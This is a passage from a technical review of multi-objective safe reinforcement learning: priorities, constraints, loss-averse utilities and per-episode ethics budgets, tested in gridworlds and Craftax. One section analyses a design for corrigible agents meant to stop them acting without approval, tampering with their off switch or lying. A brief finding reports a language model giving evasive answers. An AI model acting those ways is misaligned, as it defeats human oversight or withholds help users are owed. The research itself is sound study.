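- the agent discounts future rewards or every episode ends
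- it keeps trying every action in every state, with suitably shrinking learning rates
- τ is above zero but smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values, on every objective and in every state.

Skalse and colleagues admit that the last condition is strong, because a designer usually can't know the gaps in advance. Taken literally, it also excludes exact ties, and without ties the task reward would never affect the choice. Presumably the condition should apply only to actions whose values differ.

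They also prove a weaker result for any tolerance τ. In the long run, the agent's loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). The tolerance applies at every step, so small concessions can add up. With a tolerance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent could lose one point of safety, as much as it loses by leaving a door open in Doors.

### Constraints and a penalty that adjusts itself

In a constrained MDP, the designer limits the average cost to some level *d*. The usual way to find the best policy within that limit is the Lagrangian method, which trains the agent on

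task return − λ × (cost − *d*)

and adjusts the penalty λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − *d*))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. While the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which gives the agent more reason to avoid the cost. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks, but never below zero.

In Doors, let the cost be 1 if a door is open at the end and let the limit be 0. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the agent leaves the doors open and λ grows by 0.1 at each update. After 21 updates λ is 2.1, just above the task reward the agent loses by closing the doors, so the agent starts closing them. The cost drops to 0 and λ stops rising. Multiplying the task reward by 10 would make λ climb past 20 instead. The method finds the weight that the designer would otherwise have to calculate, provided the agent has time to adapt between updates.

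Unlike a strict priority on safety, a constraint gives no value to extra safety once the agent is below the limit, so the agent can use up whatever allowance remains. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 2 collisions per 1,000 trips. The back corridor causes 1.1, so the best policy sends the robot through the main hall on 13% of trips. This saves 16 seconds per trip on average and brings the collision rate to exactly 2. A strict priority on safety would never allow more collisions in exchange for faster trips. TLO would stay with the corridor if it picks a single route.

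If no policy can meet the limit, the constrained problem has no solution. With a limit of 0.5, λ would keep growing as long as training continued, while a lexicographic agent would settle on the safest route. Skalse and colleagues see this as a reason to use priorities when designers want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe it can be.

The two approaches are still closely related. For agents with neural networks, Skalse and colleagues turn the priority into a constraint. The algorithm first improves the agent's safety and records the level it reaches, *k*. It then improves the task while an adjustable penalty keeps safety from falling more than τ below *k*. In practice, both processes run at once, with slower updates for the lower-priority objective. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit because the algorithm bases it on the agent's own best performance.

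Skalse and colleagues compared several of their agents with three constrained methods. They ran each method ten times in each test world, which had a reward for performance and a cost for unsafe behaviour.

In the first environment, the agent balances a pole on a cart that should stay inside a safe region. The proposed agent based on Q-values earned the most reward of the agents that learned to be safe. The other two proposed agents reduced the cost more aggressively and earned less reward.

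The second is a large grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes move the agent 10% of the time. The Q-value agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. This looks like the paralysis seen in 2021, since staying well away from danger is safer than travelling past it. The other two lexicographic agents earned more reward than any constrained method and roughly matched the safer of those methods on cost.

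The last test was a busy road junction, with 10 points for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 per collision. The agents trained with each method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though most learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their agents "fail gracefully" because they pursue the second objective when the first is too hard. This is a poor way for a car to fail, since a designer would probably prefer one that stayed parked until it had learned not to crash.

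These results suggest that priority-based methods can perform competitively with constraint-based ones, but the methods solved slightly different problems, so the comparisons are inexact. Skalse and colleagues also promise safety only once learning is complete.

### Ranked objectives for an agent that accepts shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ranked objectives to corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In the basic version, the agent plays one round with a human overseer, and neither may know the full situation. The agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. It can also send messages. Five reward components, which Nayebi calls utility heads, score the round:

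1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty between 0 and 1, based on attainable utility preservation and adapted to an agent that is unsure what state it is in.
5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, between −*B* and *B*.

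The agent maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Nayebi calls the result lexicographic because the weights also have to satisfy three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅

*c*, between 0 and 1, is the smallest impact penalty that the guarantee has to prevent. Under the first condition, the agent's loss from acting without approval, 2α₁, must exceed the most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task, 2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅; halving both sides gives the condition as stated. If *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If *c* falls to 0.001, the weight on low impact has to exceed 2,000. As with the upper bound for Doors, this works because the possible gains have a maximum and the violations have a minimum size.

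Nayebi proves that in a single round, with accurate components and a perfect optimiser, the agent always waits for approval if it can, leaves its off switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It then does as well as possible on the task. People are also no worse off on average if the overseer switches the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average. This demands a lot of the overseer, who has to judge every action the agent proposes.

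A further theorem covers many rounds, imperfectly learned components and agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same five components. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But its assumptions can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, and most reinforcement learning uses values close to 1. Each safety margin must be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the first four weights plus *B*α₅. The margin for low impact is smaller than α₄, which is less than a quarter of *M* because the first three weights are larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which is equivalent to γ being below 1/9.

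The limit also loosens quickly as rounds are added. One of its factors is 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.1 this factor passes a billion by the tenth round, so even a tiny learning error makes the limit meaningless. Net benefit over many rounds has an even stricter condition, which is that the agent must earn the maximum task score in every round and make no errors.

Nayebi also argues that no single reward can secure corrigibility for every problem in a class that includes those where the agent can tamper with its reward. But a weighted sum of five components is a single reward. Any protection must therefore come from what the components measure and how large their weights are, rather than from keeping the components separate.

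The guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose components an attacker has replaced. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only when that program finishes, and no general method can tell whether a program will finish. It is feasible to check an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps.

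For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the model's probability of producing the token that ends its output, and truthfulness with fact-checking tests. Extending these signals from short chats to agents that work for hours is still an open problem. The single-round proof usefully specifies what the components should achieve, but it doesn't yet show that a deployed system would be corrigible.

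### Setting the threshold and choosing a rule

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes TLO as more controversial than a strict order because the choice of a threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". The choice is less arbitrary when an outside standard exists, such as a legal limit on emissions. Otherwise, the designer can first train an agent on safety alone to find out how safe it can be, then decide how much of that safety to give up for the task.

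The threshold should also leave room for errors in the agent's estimates. In Doors, any threshold above −1 and up to 0 selects the right route if those estimates are exact. But with a threshold of 0, a safe route fails if the agent estimates it at −0.01. A threshold of −0.5 allows an error of almost half a point in either direction.

The same threshold can be wrong in another environment. In *BreakableBottles*, an agent that carries both bottles breaks one on 27% of trips, so its average safety return is about −0.27. That passes a threshold of −0.5, so the agent has no reason to carry the bottles one at a time. A threshold of about −0.14 would be halfway between the average safety returns of the two plans. Discounting can cause a similar mistake, because it shrinks the penalty for a door left open at the end of a long episode. A designer therefore has to set the threshold to match the returns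 the agent learns, after any scaling and discounting.

TLO suits a designer who has a definite standard and wants the agent to get as close to it as possible when it can't meet it. It is sensitive to errors near the threshold, so it works best when acceptable and unacceptable outcomes are far apart. If nobody knows what level of safety is possible, a strict order with a tolerance is a better choice, although the designer should check that the agent still does its job. If the standard is an average over many episodes, such as a yearly accident rate, a constraint matches it directly, and the Lagrangian method can enforce it with most standard algorithms. Training with fixed weights that have large gaps between them is simpler than any of these methods, but it requires firm bounds on both the gains and the smallest violation.

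Once a policy meets a threshold or a limit, making it safer does not improve its ranking. Suppose the hospital robot had a fourth route that took 11 minutes and caused 1.9 collisions per 1,000 trips. With a threshold of 2, the robot would prefer this route to the back corridor, accepting 73% more collisions to save one minute.

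## Utility functions that count losses more than gains

A threshold gives safety full priority below a fixed level and none above it. A designer who doesn't know where to set that level can instead have the agent apply a concave function, which is steep for low values and flatter for high ones, to each objective's score and add the results. A one-point gain then raises the total more on an objective with a low score than on one with a high score.

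The function 1 − e^−*x* has slope e^−*x*, so an improvement counts more when the score *x* is lower. If an agent scores −2 on safety and 2 on its task, the slopes are about 7.4 and 0.14, and a small improvement in safety counts about 55 times as much as an equal improvement on the task. If both scores were 0, the improvements would count equally. The objective with the lower score gets priority, so an agent that scores 2 on safety and −2 on its task would put the task first.

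### The formulas

In 2020, Matthias Rolf proposed an early version, multi-objective reward exponentials (MORE). Smith and colleagues then designed several alternatives, including exponential loss aversion (ELA), split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) and squared error based alignment (SEBA). The table gives each formula and its results for large and small losses and gains.

| Function | Formula | *x* = −5 | *x* = −1 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 44 |
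|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e^−*x* | −148.4 | −2.7 | −0.4 | just below 0 |
| ELA | 1 − e^−*x* | −147.4 | −1.7 | 0.6 | just below 1 |
| SFELLA | ln(*x* + 1) if *x* > 0, otherwise 1 − e^−*x* | −147.4 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| SEBA, task | *x* | −5 | −1 | 1 | 44 |
| SEBA, safety | −*x*², for *x* ≤ 0 only | −25 | −1 | | |

ELA is MORE with 1 added to each component, so that an input of zero gives an output of zero. This doesn't affect the ranking of options, and agents using the two functions behaved identically in a test. Both functions have an upper limit, so increasing an already large gain adds almost nothing. SFELLA treats losses as ELA does but uses a logarithm for gains, so its output keeps rising, though more and more slowly. SEBA leaves the task reward unchanged and squares the safety violations.

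Smith and colleagues call this approach soft maximin. Under strict maximin, an agent judges each action only by its worst-scoring objective. If an action gains one point on each of nine objectives and loses one point on a tenth, while doing nothing scores 0 on all ten, the agent does nothing. In an earlier paper, Smith and colleagues point out that a strict maximin agent with dozens of objectives would usually do nothing, because almost every action makes something worse. Under SFELLA, the same action scores 9 × 0.69 − 1.72 = 4.5, so the agent takes it. If the loss were three points, the total would be about −13 and the agent would refuse, although the plain sum would still be +6. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when SFELLA rules out an action that a plain sum would allow and no other usable plan remains.

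### The choice in Doors

With SFELLA, the three routes in Doors score as follows.

| Route | Task part | Safety part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through, doors left open | ln 45 = 3.81 | 1 − e = −1.72 | 2.09 |
| Straight through, closing both doors | ln 43 = 3.76 | 0 | 3.76 |
| Round by the side corridor | ln 41 = 3.71 | 0 | 3.71 |

The agent closes the doors. Multiplying the task reward by 100 changes the first two totals to 6.67 and 8.34, so the agent still closes them. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so every route's total rises by about 4.6 and the differences between routes hardly change. With a weighted sum, the safety weight would have to rise from just over 2 to just over 200 to keep the agent closing the doors.

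The safety component has no such protection. If the designer divides it by 100, the penalty for an open door is 0.01, and leaving the doors open scores higher, 3.80 to 3.76. Leaving them open becomes the higher-scoring choice when the penalty for an open door falls below about 0.044.

Smith and colleagues' agents apply the function to Q-values rather than to totals for the whole episode. This changes the size of the gap between the options' scores, but not which option the agent chooses. For an agent that has just stepped through the second door, turning back to close it lowers the task part by about 0.02 and raises the safety part by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

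With SEBA, the agent leaves the doors open. Squaring a one-point violation leaves it unchanged, so at this scale SEBA gives the same totals as an equally weighted sum.

### Scores during and after training

Smith and colleagues compared these functions with TLO-A, which puts a threshold only on safety, in the four gridworlds from the 2021 low-impact experiments. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, ran it for 100 more without learning, and repeated this process 100 times. They tested nine versions of the rewards: the original and eight with either the task or the safety component multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

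These are the average hidden scores with the original rewards.

| World | SFELLA, during training | TLO-A, during training | SFELLA, afterwards | TLO-A, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BreakableBottles* | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| *UnbreakableBottles* | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| *Sokoban* | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

In three worlds, agents using the two rules ended up behaving about equally well, but SFELLA agents made fewer mistakes while learning. The gap was widest in *BreakableBottles*, where in some runs the TLO-A agent's task return stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. The likely cause is the paralysis seen in 2021, which can set in once an agent has picked up two bottles, because it can't put one down. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, which gets the agent moving. Making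 fewer mistakes while learning would matter for a robot that has to learn in the real world, where early mistakes do damage.

The advantage didn't hold in every environment. In *UnbreakableBottles*, a plain weighted sum scored 28.76 during training, beating both rules. In Doors, ELA scored −9.33, far below the other rules. The ceiling on ELA's utility may be the reason. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both 1 − e^−40 and 1 − e^−44 to exactly 1, so the agent gets no extra utility for finishing faster and raising its return from 40 to 44.

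SFELLA failed in *Sokoban*, where final scores fit two outcomes, 40 for the careful route and −4 for pushing the box into the corner. Its average of 4.36 is exactly what 19 careful runs and 81 corner runs would produce. The problem seems to lie in learning, because the formula gives the careful route a higher value. A score of −4 implies a task return of 46, less 50 for the two walls the box touches, so the corner is worth ln 47 − 1.72 = 2.13, while the careful route is worth ln 41 = 3.71.

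Smith and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent in *Sokoban* may need to get safety right before it pursues the task. A likely mechanism is that either push immediately loses the agent a safety point, which it recovers only if it later puts the box back. Until the agent discovers this, pushing the box into the corner looks just as safe as the careful route and takes fewer steps. Weighted-sum agents had similar trouble. With the safety component multiplied by 10, the careful route is worth 40 and the corner 36, yet their average final score was still −4. The same change did fix the problem for SFELLA, which then scored 40.

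### What rescaling did

The results after training match the arithmetic for Doors. SFELLA agents closed the doors at every scale of the task reward, while weighted-sum agents left them open at the original scale and above. Only SFELLA agents still closed the doors when the safety component was divided by 10, and no agent closed them when it was divided by 100.

Performance was more sensitive to scaling in *BreakableBottles*. Carrying two bottles reduces the safety score by only about 0.27 points on average, so dividing the safety component by 10 was enough to cut SFELLA's final score from 36 to 16.

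Making the safety component too large caused a different problem. When Smith and colleagues multiplied it by 100, SFELLA averaged −3.49 during training in *BreakableBottles*, compared with 6.05 for the weighted sum. The penalty for a broken bottle is then e^100, or about 10^43, so even a tiny risk of breaking one outweighs any possible gain on the task.

Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA would cope better than TLO-A when the scale of safety changed. In their results, SFELLA did significantly better in six of the 16 cases (though they report five in the text) and worse in two, and they call the support mixed. SFELLA's clear strength is that it tolerates changes to the task reward, but TLO-A does too, including in *Sokoban*, where SFELLA does not.

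### Coarser steps and transformed rewards

Smith and colleagues tested whether smoothness explains SFELLA's faster learning by rounding one component's Q-values before applying the curve. If smoothness helps, coarser rounding should make the agent learn more like one with a threshold. In *BreakableBottles*, rounding the safety values to the nearest whole number lowered the average training score from about 6.5 to 4.08, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39. Rounding the task values to the nearest 100 lowered the score to −40.38.

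This fits their explanation, but rounding also destroys information, which could also explain the result. An average safety loss of 0.27 rounds to zero, which hides the risk of carrying two bottles from the agent. Rounding to the nearest 100 also reduces every task return in these worlds to zero. In *UnbreakableBottles*, where the risk hardly matters, coarser safety values slightly improved the score.

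A designer could also transform each reward as it arrives, instead of transforming the Q-values. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tried this in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, keeping the other settings the same. SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors.

The transformed rewards explain the result in Doors. Each step now gives −1.72 instead of −1, and the 50 points for reaching the goal shrink to ln 51 = 3.93. Opening a door gives −1.72 but closing it gives only +0.69, so the two no longer cancel. The six-move route that leaves the doors open totals −8.1, compared with −11.9 for the eight-move route, so an agent trained perfectly on these rewards would leave the doors open.

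Smith and colleagues argue that the two methods approach the same values in the long run and differ only in how fast the agent learns. This is true for a single repeated reward, but not for rewards that add up over several steps. Skalse and Abate's theorem about concave utility functions applies to rewards that add up, and it covers the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic curves used here.

### Food, drink and gold

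Rolf built MORE for agents with continuing needs, and Smith and colleagues repeated his test. In the test, an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile separated by a gap. Each step on the food tile gives 0.1 food and uses 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile gives 0.02 drink and uses 0.018 food. A weighted-sum agent settled on one resource to avoid the loss from crossing the gap. MORE and SFELLA agents moved back and forth between the tiles, and their results were almost the same as each other's.

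The two functions differ in how they treat large gains, so Smith and colleagues added a gold tile. Gold never runs down, but collecting it uses food and drink. When a step on the tile gave 0.1 gold, both agents almost ignored it. When it gave 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent 40. The MORE agent visited most often when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 per step. Above that range, a few visits brought the agent close to the upper limit of the MORE function, and more gold added little utility.

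Smith and colleagues present this as a success for SFELLA, which gathered nearly 100 gold per 1,000 steps with a net loss of about 2 points of food and drink. But this means the agent was slowly running down its supplies to collect gold. Its record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so a steady loss of 0.002 per step never adds up to a recorded deficit of more than about 0.2, where the curve is still gentle. If food and drink stood for things people need to survive, it would be safer to use MORE, which did not seek gold.

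### Where zero lies

A utility function that treats gains and losses differently needs a zero point to separate them. Suppose the designer of Doors removes the 50 points for reaching the goal, which every route collects anyway. A weighted sum would rank the routes as before. With SFELLA, however, leaving the doors open now scores (1 − e^6) + (1 − e) = −404, and closing them scores 1 − e^8 = −2,980. The agent leaves the doors open because time has become the worst-performing objective.

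*Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) uses this dependence on zero deliberately. It subtracts a constant *c* from an objective's value before applying MORE, so the objective seems less satisfied than it is. This multiplies the objective's term by e^*c*, so *c* = 5 gives it about 148 times the weight. In the paper's gridworlds, an agent had to keep up its energy and health while satisfying its curiosity about unfamiliar squares. With *c* = 5 on both needs, it explored reliably and looked after itself. Agents that used a weighted sum explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to neglect their needs. *Priority-objective reinforcement learning* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2021) found that the rival methods it tested depended heavily on the exact reward values, while the shifted MORE performed adequately in every case.

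Choosing zero is harder for rewards that a model has learned from people's comparisons. Such a model predicts only differences between two answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all its scores for that question changes none of its predictions, but it does change the output of a curve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by choosing a reference answer for each question and applying

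ln(1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *r*ref)))

where *r* is the answer's score and *r*ref the reference score. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is a score that only about 15% of the original model's answers exceed.

The result is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. If the judgements on each quality are independent, adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Suppose one answer beats each of two references with probability 0.9, and another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same total, but after the transformation the first answer scores higher, because its probability of being good on both qualities is 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the second. Well below the reference, the curve is almost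 a straight line, so it doesn't magnify severe harm the way SFELLA does.

### How much harm a gain can buy

None of the four functions sets a hard limit on harm, but they differ greatly in how much task reward is needed to outweigh it. In Doors, a SFELLA agent would leave a door open if that raised its task return from 42 to about 240. To justify a safety loss of five points, the task return would have to grow by a factor of about 10^64, so SFELLA practically rules out large violations but still permits small ones.

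ELA is stricter because its task term can never exceed 1. If the task value is already zero or higher, no task gain can make up for a fall in safety from 0 to below −0.69. But an agent whose task value is −2 would accept a loss of nearly two points of safety to bring that value back to zero.

A designer can set a minimum safety level by choosing a utility function that falls to minus infinity as safety drops towards that level. *AETDICE* (2026) does this with a simulated walking robot, which collapsed when trained for efficiency alone. The paper adds the term ln(*x* − *R*), where *x* is the safety return and the minimum, *R*, is 80% of the highest safety return the robot could achieve. With this term, the robot stayed up without losing efficiency. However, the designer again has to choose a threshold.

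### Beyond gridworlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA only on small grids with two or three objectives. They designed it for values between about −3 and 3, yet the returns in those grids reach the forties. They propose rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, but haven't tested this.

Similar functions have since been applied to language models. These models usually receive one reward per answer, so transforming the reward is equivalent to transforming the return. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. They transformed only the harmlessness score, replacing positive values with the logarithm of 1 plus the score, as SFELLA does, and doubling negative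 values. A larger model then compared the answers with those of a model trained on the untransformed sum. The model trained with the transformation won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties, although 55% were ties. On helpfulness it won 52%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also removed each half of the curve in turn. Without the flattening above zero, the model's win rate was 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Without the doubled penalty below zero, its win rate on helpfulness was only 7%, because it often gave evasive answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra weight on losses, and flattening the gains on its own made the model much worse.

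*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to redesign molecules, avoids the ordinary average because a model can raise it by perfecting one easy property while ruining another. One alternative it uses is the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as a sum of logarithms. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but a lower geometric mean (0.3 rather than 0.5).

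All these methods require the designer to choose a utility function, and the choice may be wrong. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies for the worst case so that they stay reliable when the function is misspecified. Its algorithms provably converge for concave functions and for harder non-concave ones, and its experiments include safety training for language models.

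## Judging every episode or only the average

A designer can apply a curved utility function or a threshold to an agent's average returns, or apply it to each episode and then take the average. The results can differ. In *BreakableBottles*, an agent that carries two bottles breaks one on 27% of trips, so its average safety return is −0.27. SFELLA's formula for losses turns that average into 1 − e^0.27 = −0.31. Applied to each trip, the formula gives 0 when no bottle breaks and −1.72 when one does, which averages −0.46, so the penalty for the same risk is about 50% larger.

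The two criteria are called scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). If **G** is the list of returns from one episode, *u* is the utility function and E means the average over episodes, then

SER = *u*(E[**G**])

ESR = E[*u*(**G**)]

With a weighted sum they always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[*w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂] = *w*₁E[*G*₁] + *w*₂E[*G*₂]

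Adding a constant to the weighted sum doesn't change this. With any other utility function, the two can differ whenever returns vary between episodes.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer allows flexible starting times, early days make up for late ones and only the average journey matters, which is SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to judge each journey separately, which is ESR.

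### One violation every time, or ten now and then

Suppose two agents each earn 30 task points in every episode. One commits a single violation in each one. The other commits no violations in nine episodes out of ten and ten violations in the tenth. Both average one violation per episode.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, propose a utility function with a budget for violations:

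*u* = σ(*s*(τ − *v*)) × *R* − ρ*v*

Here *R* is the task return, *v* is the number of violations, and ρ is the penalty for each violation. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and acts as a gate on the task return. The tolerance τ sets where the gate closes, and the sharpness *s* sets how suddenly. With τ = 1.5, *s* = 12, ρ = 1 and *R* = 30, the gate closes between the first and second violations.

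| Violations in the episode | Share of task return that counts | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 28.9 |
| 2 | 0.2% | −1.9 |
| 10 | almost 0% | −10.0 |

Under SER, both agents score 28.9 because both average 30 points and one violation. Under ESR, the steady agent scores 28.9 and the erratic one scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−10) = 26.

This utility function is much more sensitive to how often an agent exceeds the budget than to how much it exceeds it by. An agent that commits two violations in every second episode also averages one per episode, but its value under ESR is only 14. A designer who worries more about rare disasters than about frequent small excesses would need a penalty that grows faster with the number of violations.

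Singh and colleagues argue for ESR on the grounds that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. That is true, but an average count of violations doesn't cancel any harm either, because an episode without violations adds zero to the count. If each violation kills an animal, both agents kill ten animals in ten episodes. The case for ESR is stronger when ten violations in one episode do more harm than ten spread across episodes, as when one patient receives ten wrong doses. It is also stronger when each episode affects a different person and everyone is entitled to the same limit, which is why the care robot's coin toss looked unfair despite its good averages.

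### What the agent has to remember

Under ESR, the best action can depend on what has already happened in the episode. Suppose an agent with the budget utility has earned 20 points and can kill a cow for another 2.5. If this is its first violation, its utility rises by 1.4. A second violation would lower its utility by 20.9 because the gate closes, and a third would lower it by about 1. The agent's surroundings are the same in all three cases, so it needs an augmented state that includes its running totals.

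*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives a two-step example with the utility *x*² + *y*². The first step always earns (1, 0), and the second offers a choice between (0, 6) and (4, 4). On the second step alone, (0, 6) is better, scoring 36 to 32. But the totals for the whole episode are (1, 6) and (5, 4), which score 37 and 41, so the agent should choose (4, 4).

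Once the agent can see its totals, a standard algorithm can optimise ESR with the history-based reward that Bowling and colleagues describe, which is the change in utility at each step:

reward for a step = *u*(totals after the step) − *u*(totals before it)

The 1.4 and −20.9 above are rewards of this kind. The budget utility is 0 at the start of an episode, so the episode's rewards add up to *u*(**G**), and an algorithm that maximises their average total maximises E[*u*(**G**)]. Singh and colleagues call this a telescoping reward because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with the potential in Doors.

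Singh and colleagues trained their main agents with γ = 0.99, which makes the cancellation inexact. In their tests, this approximation lowered the task return by about 3 points in one case and improved the results in another.

Peng, Tian and Fain extend the Bellman equation by making values depend on the time and the reward accumulated so far. Their algorithm finds an approximately optimal ESR policy for smooth utility functions when the number of objectives is fixed.

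### Four training methods in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested ESR in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and deals with wild creatures in randomly generated worlds. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to earn more points.

| Dilemma | Temptation | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Cows, bats and snails are easy food, though the agent can grow plants instead | Killing one of these creatures |
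| Sustainability | Wood is valuable | Each unit of wood beyond eight in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Killing hostile creatures clears the area | Killing one that was more than five squares away |

The ethical component is −10 for each violation. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of using it:

- a fixed penalty added to the game's reward, in three versions that end the episode at the first violation, at the fourth, or not at all
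- a weighted sum, with five different weights
- the Lagrangian method, with four different limits on average violations
- ESR with the budget utility, using a telescoping reward.

Including the control experiments, this came to 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds for every setting. Afterwards, every agent played about 2,400 episodes per setting in a version of the game without penalties or early endings, while a detector counted every violation. The game's own records include only the first kill of each type of creature, so they would have missed repeated killing.

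Without any ethical component, the agent averaged 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Agents that almost never broke the rule averaged about 31 points, roughly 16% less, whichever method trained them. On a graph of average return against average violations, all four methods lay along the same frontier.

Singh and colleagues expected this. As in the care robot's coin toss, weighted sums and mixtures of their best policies can match any combination of averages. If a method appeared to beat the weighted sum on such a graph, it would only mean that somebody had tuned the weighted sum badly.

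Singh and colleagues saw the differences when they looked at individual episodes. They compared No Killing agents with similar average returns, using a budget of one violation per episode.

| Agent | Average return | Episodes over budget | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
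| Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent in the table isn't an ideal match for the ESR agent, because it earned a point more and broke the rule more often. But the ESR agent also compares well with a stricter weighted-sum agent, which averaged only 32.9 points and still had 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes.

The agents' access to the running totals didn't explain the advantage. Singh and colleagues gave these totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. One that averaged 32.5 points had 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, about as many as an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar average score.

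The ESR agent went over budget in slightly fewer episodes than the Lagrangian agent, roughly 10 out of 2,400 compared with 31. But it killed an animal in more episodes, 56% compared with 48%. (One of the paper's tables gives 48% for the ESR agent, but its rate of 0.0017 violations per step, over episodes of about 330 steps, fits 56%.) The ESR agent killed roughly 56 animals per 100 episodes and the Lagrangian agent roughly 49, so someone who cares equally about every animal would have a slight reason to prefer the Lagrangian agent.

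### Looser budgets and the other dilemmas

Allowing more violations didn't increase the ESR agents' return. As the budget rose from one to two to four violations, the average return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2, while violations in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first violation accounts for most of the temptation.

Imperfect training may be another reason. The weighted-sum agent that averaged 35.3 points committed about one violation per episode and rarely more than two. It would have scored about 34 on the four-violation utility, while the agent trained on that utility earned only 33.2 points even before subtracting the penalty for its violations. The discounting approximation could explain much of this shortfall.

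In Sustainability, the gap between ESR and the Lagrangian method was much larger. When both agents scored about 34.5 points, the ESR agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for ESR and 3.73 for the Lagrangian method. The two ESR figures can't describe a single pool of episodes, because if a tenth of them had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. Averaging over separate seeds could explain the mismatch, since training collapsed in one of them. The test also gave agents little reason to exceed the violation budget, because an extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points and each violation carried a penalty of 1.

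Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma, because even without an ethical component, the agent killed distant creatures only about 14 times in a million steps.

A utility function fitted to data can misrank episodes unlike those in the data. For each dilemma, Singh and colleagues also trained a small neural network to reproduce their own ranking of episodes, using episodes played by other agents. In Proportional Force, none of those episodes had more than one violation, so the network had to extrapolate to worse ones. Among high-scoring episodes, it ranked those with three violations above those with one. The agent trained on it averaged about 1.5 points less than the agent trained on the written formula and was no safer. On No Killing, where the data included episodes with up to 11 violations, the fitted and written versions performed about equally well.

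### Why chance makes averages hard to learn

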